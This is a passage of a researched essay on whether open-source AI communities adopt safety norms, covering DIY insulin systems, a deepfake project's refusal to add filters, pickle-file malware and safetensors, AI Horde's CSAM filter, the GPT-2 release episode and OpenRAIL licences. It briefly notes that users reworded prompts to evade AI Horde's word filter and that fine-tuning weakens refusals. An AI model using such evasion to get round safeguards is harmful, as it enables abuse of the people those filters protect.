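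*Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* reached a more optimistic conclusion. It traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. The two findings are compatible, since this one describes a single policy on an exceptional site and the other describes an average across hundreds of sites.

Rule by a few could help or hurt safety. A handful of leaders can ban something harmful without waiting for a majority to agree. But they are also likely to be the people who built the tool and most want it to succeed.

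### When would members enforce a safety norm?

Together these studies suggest that a safety norm is likely to form only if members deal with the same people repeatedly and the group has something it can withhold, although none of the studies was designed to test this. Ostrom's group found that where users didn't know each other and couldn't communicate, they overused the resource much as the pessimists predicted. Debian can withhold access to its code, but a group can't withhold a model that somebody has already downloaded.

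Other members must also be able to see the violation. A wiki records every edit, but a picture generated at home leaves no public trace. Some of the harm must fall on members, because otherwise enforcement depends on people who are willing to quarrel with their friends to protect strangers.

### Home-built insulin systems

Mistakes in diabetes software can harm the user almost immediately. People with type 1 diabetes have to adjust their insulin many times a day, and an overdose is dangerous. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* traces home-built artificial pancreas systems to a community of patients and families that formed in 2013 under the name #WeAreNotWaiting. In Beyond Type 1's *The Future of OpenAPS with Dana Lewis*, Lewis describes how she and Scott Leibrand took one person's method for reading a glucose sensor and another's for controlling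 an insulin pump, and in December 2014 connected them through an algorithm that adjusted the dose automatically. They named the system OpenAPS, for "open artificial pancreas system", and published it so that others could build one as safely as possible.

Safety was part of OpenAPS's design from early on. The project describes its purpose as keeping blood glucose in a safe range at all times. Its safety notice requires a fully working pump and sensor that American or European regulators have approved. OpenAPS also warns newcomers that they will have to build the system themselves. In *Safety first*, the developers of AndroidAPS, a later version for phones, tell users to watch the system constantly and to keep games off the phone, since malware could interfere with it. AndroidAPS and another phone app, Loop, are separate projects and could have dropped OpenAPS's safety design, but according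 to Diabettech, both made it central to their own.

Regulators did not impose this, as OpenAPS was never a commercial product and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not regulate it. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* calls the movement highly organised by the standards of amateur medicine, with users who analyse their own data and publish in academic journals. But it also reports that professional bodies advised clinicians against recommending such systems, and that the FDA warned against unauthorised devices after a patient had an accidental overdose.

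The clinical evidence is encouraging. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*, discuss a randomised trial of AndroidAPS in which each participant tried more than one treatment. Blood-sugar control was similar to that of commercial systems, and no safety concerns arose. The trial had 20 participants and four weeks of use, so it could easily have missed a rare but serious failure. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, surveyed 62 users in Brazil. Their average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. People who build and run such a system are probably more careful than most, which would make these results better than typical patients would get.

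OpenAPS meets the last of the four conditions almost perfectly, because the person at risk is the user or, often, the child of the parent who built the system. Mistakes are also visible, at least to the user, because the sensor keeps reporting. Losing access to the community could matter a great deal to users who have no substitute. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* reports that none of the main commercial systems was approved or on sale in China.

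It is harder to tell how much of this care is a norm. Someone may follow the instructions only to avoid an overdose, and may never have spoken to another member. The insulin projects show that volunteers can be very careful when carelessness would hurt them or their children, but they give less reason to expect the same care for strangers.

### Eleven people from a face-swapping project

A deepfake, in the original sense, is a video that puts one person's face on another's body. An anonymous Reddit user released the first widely available program for making them, and several open-source projects grew out of that code. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in one of these projects, including developers, moderators and users. No company backed the project, and its online spaces often had more than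 500 people in them at once. The study came out two months before Stable Diffusion's weights were released.

Widder and colleagues chose this project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and one of its leaders circulated the invitation to take part. The interviews therefore show how people who publicly opposed misuse explained their choices, but not how common such people are. The interviewees may also have described their conduct more favourably than an observer would.

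All eleven were men. A 2019 study cited by Widder and colleagues found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, and nearly all of that pornography depicted famous women. Under Ostrom's third principle, people affected by a rule have a say in changing it, but here the people whom a weak rule could harm most had no part in writing it.

### Why the developers thought they couldn't prevent misuse

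One of their arguments drew on the free-software movement's principle that everyone should be able to run a program for any purpose, which the movement calls Freedom 0. The project used the GNU General Public License, which grants that right and requires people who distribute modified versions to grant it too. "There are no restrictions on it," one leader said. "And we can't do anything about that."

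He was partly right, because a stricter licence would have needed the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But he had helped choose the licence, and it restricted him less than he suggested. Although it let other people remove a filter from the program, it didn't stop the developers from including one or require them to help anybody who asked.

The Free Software Foundation makes a serious case for Freedom 0. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, Widder summarises its view that a licence shouldn't prohibit even torture. The foundation argues that such a term would be unenforceable, and that users could hardly comply with every condition at once if one author banned military use and another banned meat production. This is an argument against putting ethics into licences, but it doesn't show that developers should leave safeguards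 out of their own version.

Interviewees also argued that tools are neutral. One said you can't blame a paint company when somebody paints an offensive picture, and others compared the project to Photoshop. The comparison has some force, since face-swapping has legitimate uses in satire and film. But face-swapping software, unlike paint, makes one kind of picture much easier to produce than the rest. Some interviewees also believed that the program's difficulty kept out people with bad intentions. If so, its design affects who misuses it, and a developer who makes it easier to use shares some responsibility for the result.

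The most common argument may have been that deepfakes were inevitable because the original code was everywhere, rival programs existed, and a ban would drive the work underground. "This genie's out of the bottle," one participant said. One leader thought that somebody had probably used the project to try to influence an election, but said that without it they would have used another app.

Shutting down one project wouldn't have ended deepfakes, but it might have meant fewer victims. The developers were proud of making a difficult technology accessible to ordinary people, and they were working to make the results more realistic. If that work helped artists, it presumably helped some abusers too.

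Some participants went further and argued that spreading deepfakes would protect the public by teaching people not to trust video. That distrust might make a fake political speech less effective. It gives much less protection to a woman in a fake pornographic video, who can suffer humiliation and lose work even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

### What they did instead

The leaders believed they couldn't control what people did with the code, so they set rules for their own spaces and limited whom they would help. They stated on the project's GitHub page that the software was for ethical uses. They also banned NSFW ("not safe for work") material from their chat server and forum, where even discussing it would get a member expelled without further warning. And they refused technical help to anyone who wanted to make pornography. One of them explained, "Best we can do is say, we refuse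 to support you."

The ban also covered consensual pornography, which several of them did not object to. One leader pointed out that he couldn't know whether a man asking for help wanted to put his wife's face in a video or the face of the neighbours' 12-year-old daughter, and he wasn't willing to spend his evenings finding out. A blanket rule is crude, but volunteers can enforce it without investigating anyone.

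Refusing help fitted the project's beliefs about freedom, because the volunteers were deciding what to do with their own labour. It also withheld the one thing people couldn't copy, which was experienced members' knowledge of how to get the program working. A stranger could download the program in a minute, but it needed a lot of manual set-up.

This comes closer to a safety norm than anything in the licence. Regular members were often hostile to newcomers who asked for tips on pornography, and the users Widder and colleagues interviewed thought the leaders were doing about all they could. The researchers call this a clear effect. It shows that members accepted the rules, but nobody measured whether fewer people made abusive videos. The leaders had their own doubts because, as one said, people making such videos are "not going to tell us."

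The members didn't fully agree either. At least one participant thought it was acceptable to make pornography of somebody without her consent, as long as nobody else saw it. One leader sometimes discovered pornographic uses in the program's crash reports. He conceded that he could ban those users as soon as he saw the reports, but he tried not to read that part. He lost nothing by ignoring violations, whereas enforcing the rule would have deprived him of reports that helped him fix bugs.

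Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faulty code from harms caused by how people use working code. Openness helps with the first kind. One participant recalled a closed-source face-swapping app whose author had hidden a program in it to mine cryptocurrency on users' computers. Open code makes such a program much easier to spot. But reading the code doesn't reveal who is using it or whose photographs they are using it on.

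### What Google and GitHub had to do with it

The project's rules came partly from outside pressure. After press coverage linked it to non-consensual pornography, Google dropped it from search results and GitHub made visitors log in before they could see it. Discord banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to the delisting and the login wall. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct for contributors, which GitHub required before it would lift the wall.

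In Ostrom's terms, the companies had turned the project's reputation into a shared resource. One person's abusive video could now make the software harder for everyone to find, so members had a self-interested reason to discourage such videos. Professional deepfake artists had a similar reason because the stigma hurt their business, and some had started calling their work "synthetic media".

The leaders may still have been sincere. Several participants talked about consent with evident conviction, and one leader remembered that they had all agreed on the statement spontaneously. Interviews after the event can't establish how much each motive mattered. But protecting a reputation differs from protecting victims. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if somebody misused the software, but it would bother him if the resulting video went viral with the project's name attached. Reputational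 pressure works best against misuse that outsiders can see and connect to the project.

The pressure was also uneven. The leaders complained that a rival project apparently faced no such restrictions, even though its GitHub page linked directly to a pornographic website whose forums offered technical support. This was unfair to the project that had cleaned itself up. It also made the leaders' refusal to help less effective, because anyone they turned away could seek help elsewhere.

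### Would a filter only create a fork?

The leaders had considered building in a filter to detect and block pornographic content. They decided against it mainly because they feared a fork, an independent copy developed by others. Anyone could "rip it out again," as one said, and publish the result. Another thought that everyone would then move to the unfiltered copy, which would have no ethical guidelines or moderators.

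Forking limits every rule in open-source software, including good ones. The threat that people would leave helped Debian's members restrain an overbearing leader, but it also discouraged the face-swapping project's leaders from restraining their users. One participant noted that a company that runs face-swapping on its own server doesn't have this problem, because its users never get the code.

The best reply came from another participant, who said that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly aren't interested in how the software works and just want the result. He said a built-in restriction would "stop a lot of people already", even though very good programmers could remove it. Widder makes a similar point in his Stack Overflow essay, comparing misuse to computer security, where nobody expects to prevent every attack but making one less likely is still worth the effort.

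The reply is incomplete, though, because once one good programmer removes the filter, unskilled users can download the unfiltered fork. The outcome then depends on how many of them find the fork and get it working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse the program and that existing norms deter 100 of them. A filter would reduce misuse if fewer than 90% of the 1,000 got around it. If publicity about the fork attracted another 300 people who wanted to misuse the program, that threshold would fall to about 69% of the 1,300.

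The leader's argument therefore holds only if nearly everyone would find the fork or the norms were already deterring many people. Such deterrence is hard to reconcile with his colleague's remark that abusers don't announce themselves. Nearly everyone might find the fork, since one participant recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, copies spread widely. But a fork needs people to maintain it, and search engines and hosts can make it harder to find. A rival without ethical rules already existed, so many of the users the leaders feared losing could have left before.

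Who wants the unfiltered version also matters. The developers of Loop and AndroidAPS kept OpenAPS's safety design, and a version without it would mainly endanger the people who installed it. An unfiltered face-swapping program endangers other people and appeals most to those the filter would have stopped.

The project never tried the filter, so the interviews can't settle the argument. Widder and colleagues recommended that researchers study how long such restrictions last and what effect they have.

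## Which safety practices took hold without compulsion?

The face-swapping project's leaders considered a filter and decided against it, but other volunteers have adopted safeguards that no law required. If members act mainly on dangers to themselves, safeguards for users should spread easily, while safeguards for outsiders should depend on something more, such as an identifiable leader, a risk of prosecution, or shared computers whose owners can refuse work. Only some cases fit this prediction well.

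### Model files that could run programs

In 2022 people commonly shared image models as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models, saved models this way by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Some of them fetch and run other functions, because rebuilding a complicated object can require that. The author of a file can therefore make it run harmful code when someone loads the model.

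*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011 and reports that researchers have found files on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control. But few people in machine learning outside the security world knew of the problem, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The problem became more pressing once thousands of hobbyists were downloading checkpoints from pseudonymous strangers.

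Volunteers first tried to detect malicious files. In November 2022 a user called diStyApps started a scanner with a graphical interface (Ecosyste.ms, *Stable-Diffusion-Pickle-Scanner-GUI*). AUTOMATIC1111's interface refused to load any file with instructions outside a short list of harmless ones, unless the user switched the check off. Hugging Face began showing which functions each uploaded file would import (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). Scanning is difficult because harmless models sometimes use the same functions as malicious ones. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner that Hugging Face uses and found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

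### A format with no room for instructions

Hugging Face released a replacement called safetensors in September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's weights came out. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header, which lists the name, number type and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. Loading the file copies these numbers into memory without executing any code. The drawback is that developers can't store the model's architecture or any custom code in the file, so the program that opens it must already have them (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*).

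EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI then paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. Two consultants examined it from 20 to 24 March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity. The most interesting was that the library didn't check whether the header accounted for all the data, so someone could add extra bytes and produce a file that two programs would read as two different models. Hugging Face fixed this.

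The auditors also warned about the tool that converts old files, because it has to open a pickle file before converting it. They did not determine how severe the problem was. In February 2024, researchers at another security firm, HiddenLayer, showed how an attacker could use this weakness to hijack Hugging Face's online converter.

### How far did safetensors spread?

Some users upheld the safety norm by pressing model makers to switch to safetensors. Around the start of 2023, a user named yonosoy told the group aipicasso, in a thread titled *Report*, that Microsoft's antivirus program had flagged its model, and asked for a safetensors version. The group thanked the user and made one. In a similar thread, also titled *Report*, halr9000 felt sure that the alarm was false but called it "annoying and preventable with safetensors."

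Most developers, however, needed someone to convert their files for them. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. In 95.7% of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, the owner had accepted a file from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Anyone can run this tool on someone else's public model, and it then sends the owner a converted copy to approve. Across all of Hugging Face, owners had accepted 13.9% of these offers and 83.5% were still open, though the acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

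Not everyone accepted safetensors for safety reasons. One developer told a sceptic that the point was less precaution than speed, because the files "are loaded much faster into WebUI". EleutherAI says they load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. After the audit, Hugging Face also added safetensors to the standard installation of its main software library, so developers could use it without having thought about the choice. It planned to make the format the default for saving models.

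Estimates of how many open models still use pickle vary with the sample. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023. Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9%, with 21% offering nothing else. Qin and colleagues used almost the same popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3%. The earlier sample included old models, so the last two figures don't measure a 35-point fall in about a year, but they do suggest that makers of new models have mostly switched away from pickle while old files stay online. The recent models that still use pickle include some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so hobbyists aren't the only ones still using it.

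Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over about two years. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't show which file people downloaded. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories that had converted their models also kept the old files.

PyTorch introduced a rival fix in late 2022, a restricted loader that reads pickle files but blocks dangerous functions. It did worse than safetensors. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model the loader couldn't open. Some library maintainers turned it off so that their users' models would still load. Safetensors made loading faster, which probably helped it at least as much as fear of viruses did. In April 2026 safetensors moved to the PyTorch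 Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, the library whose default had caused much of the security problem.

The safetensors format protects only the person who opens the file. A deepfake adapter saved in it harms the person it depicts just as much as one saved in the older format.

### Malicious add-ons for ComfyUI

ComfyUI's add-ons, called custom nodes, are programs, so a format for storing numbers can't make them safe. In June 2024 the Reddit user u/AppleBotzz was promoting a node named ComfyUI_LLMVISION. vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) reports that researchers reviewed the node's code and confirmed that it stole browser passwords and other private information. The hackers said they were protesting against AI art, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*.

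After a second incident, ComfyUI (2025) announced tighter restrictions on its registry, a central catalogue of add-ons. The registry already had security checks and let the team ban a dangerous add-on quickly. The new arrangements were tested that October, when someone uploaded add-ons containing malware under names that suggested image-enlarging tools. ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* reports that an automatic scanner flagged them, staff reviewed the code, and the team banned them four days after the first upload. By then people had downloaded them 790 times.

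Few people read an add-on's code before installing it, so users depended on a central team even though they were the ones at risk. The registry can't help someone who installs an add-on straight from GitHub, where ComfyUI_LLMVISION was hosted.

Users don't always protect themselves when they could, because self-interest makes people careful only about dangers they notice. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes an attacker who scanned the internet for ComfyUI installations that their owners had left exposed, and used custom nodes to make them mine cryptocurrency. The owners pay for the electricity, but they can easily overlook a graphics card that runs a little slower.

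### AI Horde and other people's graphics cards

AI Horde is a free network of volunteers who lend their computers to strangers (dbzer0, *State of the AI Horde*, 2023). Someone without a good graphics card sends a prompt, and a volunteer's machine, called a worker, generates the picture. A stranger could therefore ask for sexual images of children, and the worker might generate them without the volunteer knowing.

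The network's founder, dbzer0, banned such images from the start. Some volunteers apparently wanted filters as well. When a new version of the worker software came without the ordinary nudity filter, they seem to have stayed on the old one, since dbzer0 told them in *NSFW filter is back* that they no longer had a reason to avoid upgrading. The update that restored the filter also began flagging and logging requests that contained certain combinations of words.

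Filtering by words alone took up weeks of dbzer0's time because people kept rewording their requests. dbzer0's *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* describes a further check for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), made on the finished picture. The worker uses CLIP, the OpenAI model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, to estimate how well various words fit the picture. It blocks pictures that show signs of both children and pornography, but allows either alone. dbzer0's own tests produced few false alarms, mostly with anime. dbzer0 didn't expect to catch everything, but aimed to frustrate offenders until they left.

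One reader objected at length, arguing that invented images hurt nobody and might draw people away from material made by abusing real children. The reader claimed that "all statistics" supported this but cited none. The reader also assumed that no real child is involved, but researchers have found abuse images in data used to train Stable Diffusion, and people can make generators reproduce a real child's face.

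The reader's other, stronger proposal was that if the workers were really volunteers, each should be able to decide whether to switch the filter off. dbzer0 replied that volunteers didn't want to make such images, and that both they and the network's servers faced legal danger, "an existential risk we cannot take." One volunteer's choice could endanger the whole network. dbzer0 added that the software was free, so the reader could run an uncensored version independently.

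Central servers give dbzer0 some power to enforce rules. After hostile users raided the part of the network that generates text, dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* announced that untrusted users could add no more than three workers each. Text workers also had to earn trust before connecting through a VPN, which hides a computer's address. These rules don't affect what people generate at home. AI Horde's filter is available as a separate package, *horde-safety*, though it is built mainly for the network's own workers. Other services did less. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Fortune that Civitai lacked safety measures against making images of children.

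### What Pony Diffusion left out

Pony Diffusion is a family of checkpoints for cartoon and anime pictures, made by the developer AstraliteHeart. AstraliteHeart trained version 6 on about 2.6 million images, with roughly equal numbers of safe, questionable and explicit ones. The developer nevertheless announced that the training data excluded explicit images of underage characters, that artists could opt out, and that the captions didn't include artists' names.

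Removing artists' names from captions works because an image model learns to connect words with pictures. If no caption mentions an artist, typing the artist's name should have little effect, unless the base model had already learned it. The artist's pictures may still influence the results, but users can't easily ask for that style. In an article about version 7, AstraliteHeart describes the absence of artist tags as deliberate.

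Pony's users run the model on their own computers, so AstraliteHeart had no shared machines to protect. Explicit pictures of children carry legal risk in many places, but that doesn't explain removing artists' names. Money may have contributed, since the same article asks companies and fans to support version 7, and sponsors tend to dislike controversy. The simplest explanation is that AstraliteHeart thought these choices were right and could make them alone, because whoever assembles the training data decides what goes into it.

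The practice didn't become widespread. Users of at least one other model trained on tagged anime art have compiled lists of the artists it can imitate.

### A student decides not to release GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse, such as automated spam and fake news. It planned to release bigger versions in stages. That June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, said he had replicated the largest one, with 1.5 billion parameters, and would publish his version on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to.

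*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews, describes how Leahy weighed whether to release a model like GPT-2. Leahy had spent about 200 hours on the project and got most of the computing free from Google. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and he thought it was "much cooler to do something scary". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, and some of GPT-2's developers talked to him for about an hour and told him more about how propagandists might use such a model. He was grateful but still inclined to release it.

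Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group Leahy admired that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris didn't think this model would do much damage, but he argued that researchers would one day build something dangerous and need time to check it, so the field should get used to letting people be cautious. This persuaded Leahy completely. He didn't want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm, even though most of the people who had written to him seemed to favour release.

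Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, which turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had already published. Commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode, called the decision symbolic, and Leahy agreed. One commenter suspected that a principled refusal also appealed to him more because the copy had failed.

Better evidence for a norm comes from the team behind Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Its lead author told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the model, but he initially held back the largest version because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way". He was deferring to colleagues' concerns that he didn't share. The restraint was partial, since his team published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked for it by email.

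The norm lasted only a few months. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reasoned that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, but they had just replicated one. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and the Grover team then released theirs. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November and said it was following its original plan, but one of Shevlane's interviewees admitted that the rival models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane considers the staged release a partial success because malicious users had to wait four to seven months for a comparable model.

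Leahy soon took the opposite course. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, in the open. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, argues that researchers without large budgets needed such models for safety work. It also argues that most of the damage had happened when OpenAI's paper showed how simple GPT-3 was to build, and that GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe.

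Much the same was true of GPT-2 in 2019, so these arguments would also have justified releasing Leahy's first model. EleutherAI did still rule out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. That limit preserved some of Shlegeris's caution, but only for a case that volunteers were unlikely to face.

### Does it matter who gets hurt?

Users asked for safetensors because they were afraid of viruses, but no similar group seems to have asked Pony's maker to protect artists. That much fits the hypothesis, but protecting users took more organising than it predicts. A company wrote the safetensors format, converted other people's files to it and changed the defaults, and ComfyUI needed a team to police its registry.

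The evidence on practices that protect others is harder to interpret. AI Horde had an identifiable leader, legal exposure and shared servers, so it's unclear which of them mattered. The GPT-2 episode suggests that neither legal exposure nor shared servers are necessary, since Leahy and the Grover team apparently feared no prosecution and had no shared service to protect. They cared what other researchers thought of them, in a field small enough for a student to get a call with OpenAI's head of policy. An anonymous uploader of adapters has much less reason to care what researchers think.

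Control may matter more than any of the three conditions. AI Horde's founder ran the servers, Pony's maker chose the training data, and Leahy alone held his copy of the weights. Each could protect strangers without first persuading a large group, but none could require anyone else to do the same. Such cases are probably also easier to find than failures, because developers seldom write about safeguards they considered and dropped.

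## Do the original developer's limits survive in modified copies?

AI Horde's founder and Pony's maker could set limits only on what they controlled. The developer of a popular base model can influence more models, because thousands descend from it. Before other people start changing the model, its developer can build safeguards into the software, attach conditions to the licence, write warnings, or leave harmful material out of the training data.

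Software safeguards are the easiest to lose. Stable Diffusion shipped with an image filter that users could switch off. Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's trained refusals.

### A licence that follows the model

Apache 2.0 and MIT, the most common open-source licences for AI models, let people use a model for any purpose. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed using licences to forbid particular uses instead. They thought companies' ethical guidelines were hard to enforce and legislation would lag behind the technology, whereas a copyright owner can already sue for breach of a licence. Several of them belonged to a volunteer initiative called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. An OpenRAIL licence, the kind Stable Diffusion came with, lets anyone use, change and share a model for any purpose except those the licence lists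 as prohibited.

The prohibitions are supposed to follow the model. Anyone who passes on an OpenRAIL model, or a model derived from it, must include at least the same restrictions (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023, *Stronger Together*). If one person fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on watercolours and another merges the result with a third model, the ban on harassing people still applies to whoever downloads the merged file. The GPL, which the face-swapping project used, works in a similar way but passes on freedoms instead of prohibitions. Pistilli and colleagues hoped that the restrictions would eventually become a community norm, as sharing changes has for many programmers who use the GPL.

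When the norm fails, someone still has to enforce the licence. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that this falls to the model's owner, who must discover the violation and then go to court or arbitration. This is a serious weakness when the victim is a bystander. A man who uses Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of a former colleague breaks the licence, but she isn't a party to it. She may have other legal claims against him, but enforcing the licence would require the owner to learn about pictures made on a home computer and care enough to sue.

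Three years later, two of the same researchers and two new colleagues published *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), which described the tools for tracking whether people obey such licences as "severely lacking". Code scanners can find a restricted model in someone's software, but they are much less useful for finding out what that person does with it. The researchers suggested watermarks in a model's output, ways to recognise a copied model, and a public forum for complaints. A complaint gives the victim some part in the process, but only if she knows which model the man used.

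### How far did OpenRAIL spread?

Stable Diffusion helped make OpenRAIL common very quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted Hugging Face repositories under RAIL licences:

| Date | Repositories under RAIL licences | Share of repositories with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
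| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) shows the same trend but a slower rise over the first four months, from 0.5% to 7%.

Text-to-image models were the most common type to carry these licences. Many of their makers probably used these licences because they had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, whose licence required them to pass on its restrictions, and not because they had weighed the ethics of licensing. The requirement worked in that sense, but it worked less well among the most popular models, since RAIL licences came only fourth in McDuff and colleagues' ranking by downloads.

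The share of RAIL licences then fell, though the number of models carrying them kept growing. McDuff and colleagues (2025) put RAIL licences at 12.1% and conventional open-source licences at 61.5%. These must be shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence, because the other million or so had none. About 79,000 models therefore carried a RAIL licence, nearly twice as many as in January 2024. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), which covers about 2.9 million models, still ranks OpenRAIL as the third most common family of licences, behind Apache and MIT. Almost 70% of those models had no licence.

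OpenRAIL also split into many versions. McDuff and colleagues built a website where developers could assemble their own licence from 10 compulsory restrictions and 15 optional ones, and people created over 300 licences there in 14 months. A custom licence is convenient for the developer, but anyone who combines several models has to find and obey the restrictions on each one. McDuff and colleagues warned in 2024 that too many variants would confuse users and weaken the licences' effect.

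### Small losses in each generation

Hugging Face lets uploaders record which model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for the site's 1.86 million models. They compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of "parent" and "child" models and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them.

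That means about 85% of the children kept their parent's licence, which is better than one might expect from a crowd of strangers with little fear of being sued. But some trees have five generations or more, and the losses compound. If every generation changed licences at the same rate, and nobody ever changed back, then:

share still under the original licence after k generations = (1 − 0.15)ᵏ

That gives 61% after three generations and 44% after five. People may well change restrictive licences more often, since the 15% is an average that includes permissive licences, which they have less reason to change.

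The changes mostly go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, and 84% of the changes followed that order. Stable Diffusion's original licence, Meta's Llama licences and Google's Gemma licence are near the start, while Apache 2.0 and several other licences without behavioural restrictions come later. The Gemma licence prohibits using the model for pornography and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement. But when a child of Gemma has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

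Relabelling a model doesn't legally remove the restrictions because, as RedMonk points out, people can't grant rights they don't have. But the next user sees an MIT license on the page and has no reason to suspect that Google prohibited anything. Users like this won't know about the restrictions, so the restrictions can't become a norm among them.

### Does software keep the restrictions?

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into other people's programs. They took 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python code that loaded them, rather than just mentioning them in a comment. They found 136,375 repositories using 6,999 of the models. By the researchers' rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and a repository broke the model's licence. Licences written for machine learning often restrict use, but only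 0.4% of the links from models with these licences led to a repository with the same kind of licence.

These figures sound damning, but they depend heavily on the rules for deciding what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues ran the same links through two older sets of rules, one from the European Union's licensing tool and one from an earlier study of AI models:

| Step | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | EU rules | Earlier study's rules |
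|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to software | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

Most of the difference in the second row comes from cases where a model had a machine-learning licence and the software had a permissive one. These account for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts, and without them the rate would be 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues count them as conflicts because machine-learning licences commonly require software to include the model's original terms, a requirement they think the older rules don't account for.

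They have a point, but many of these programs probably contain no copy of the model. The code names the model, and the user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, which displays the original licence. It's debatable whether such a program has to repeat the terms. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that programmers don't mention the restrictions than that a third of them are breaking the law. It also doesn't measure harmful use, since a program with the wrong licence may do something harmless, such as sorting photographs.

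Some people drop the restrictions because they object to them, as the face-swapping developers' faith in unrestricted software suggests. But people also drop terms that hardly anyone objects to. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. Yet Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Even when models came with everything required, only 5.75% of the applications that used them kept the notice.

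Carelessness is a better explanation for missing copyright notices than opposition to restrictions, since keeping a notice doesn't stop anyone from using a model as they like. Hugging Face makes carelessness easier by letting developers show the licence as just a label on the page. On GitHub, where programmers usually include a licence file, 74.2% of the applications in the same study had complete paperwork for their own code. If carelessness is the main problem, better defaults could fix much of it. Hugging Face could automatically copy a model's licence to modified versions, just as its conversion tool spread safetensors among developers who hadn't asked for it.

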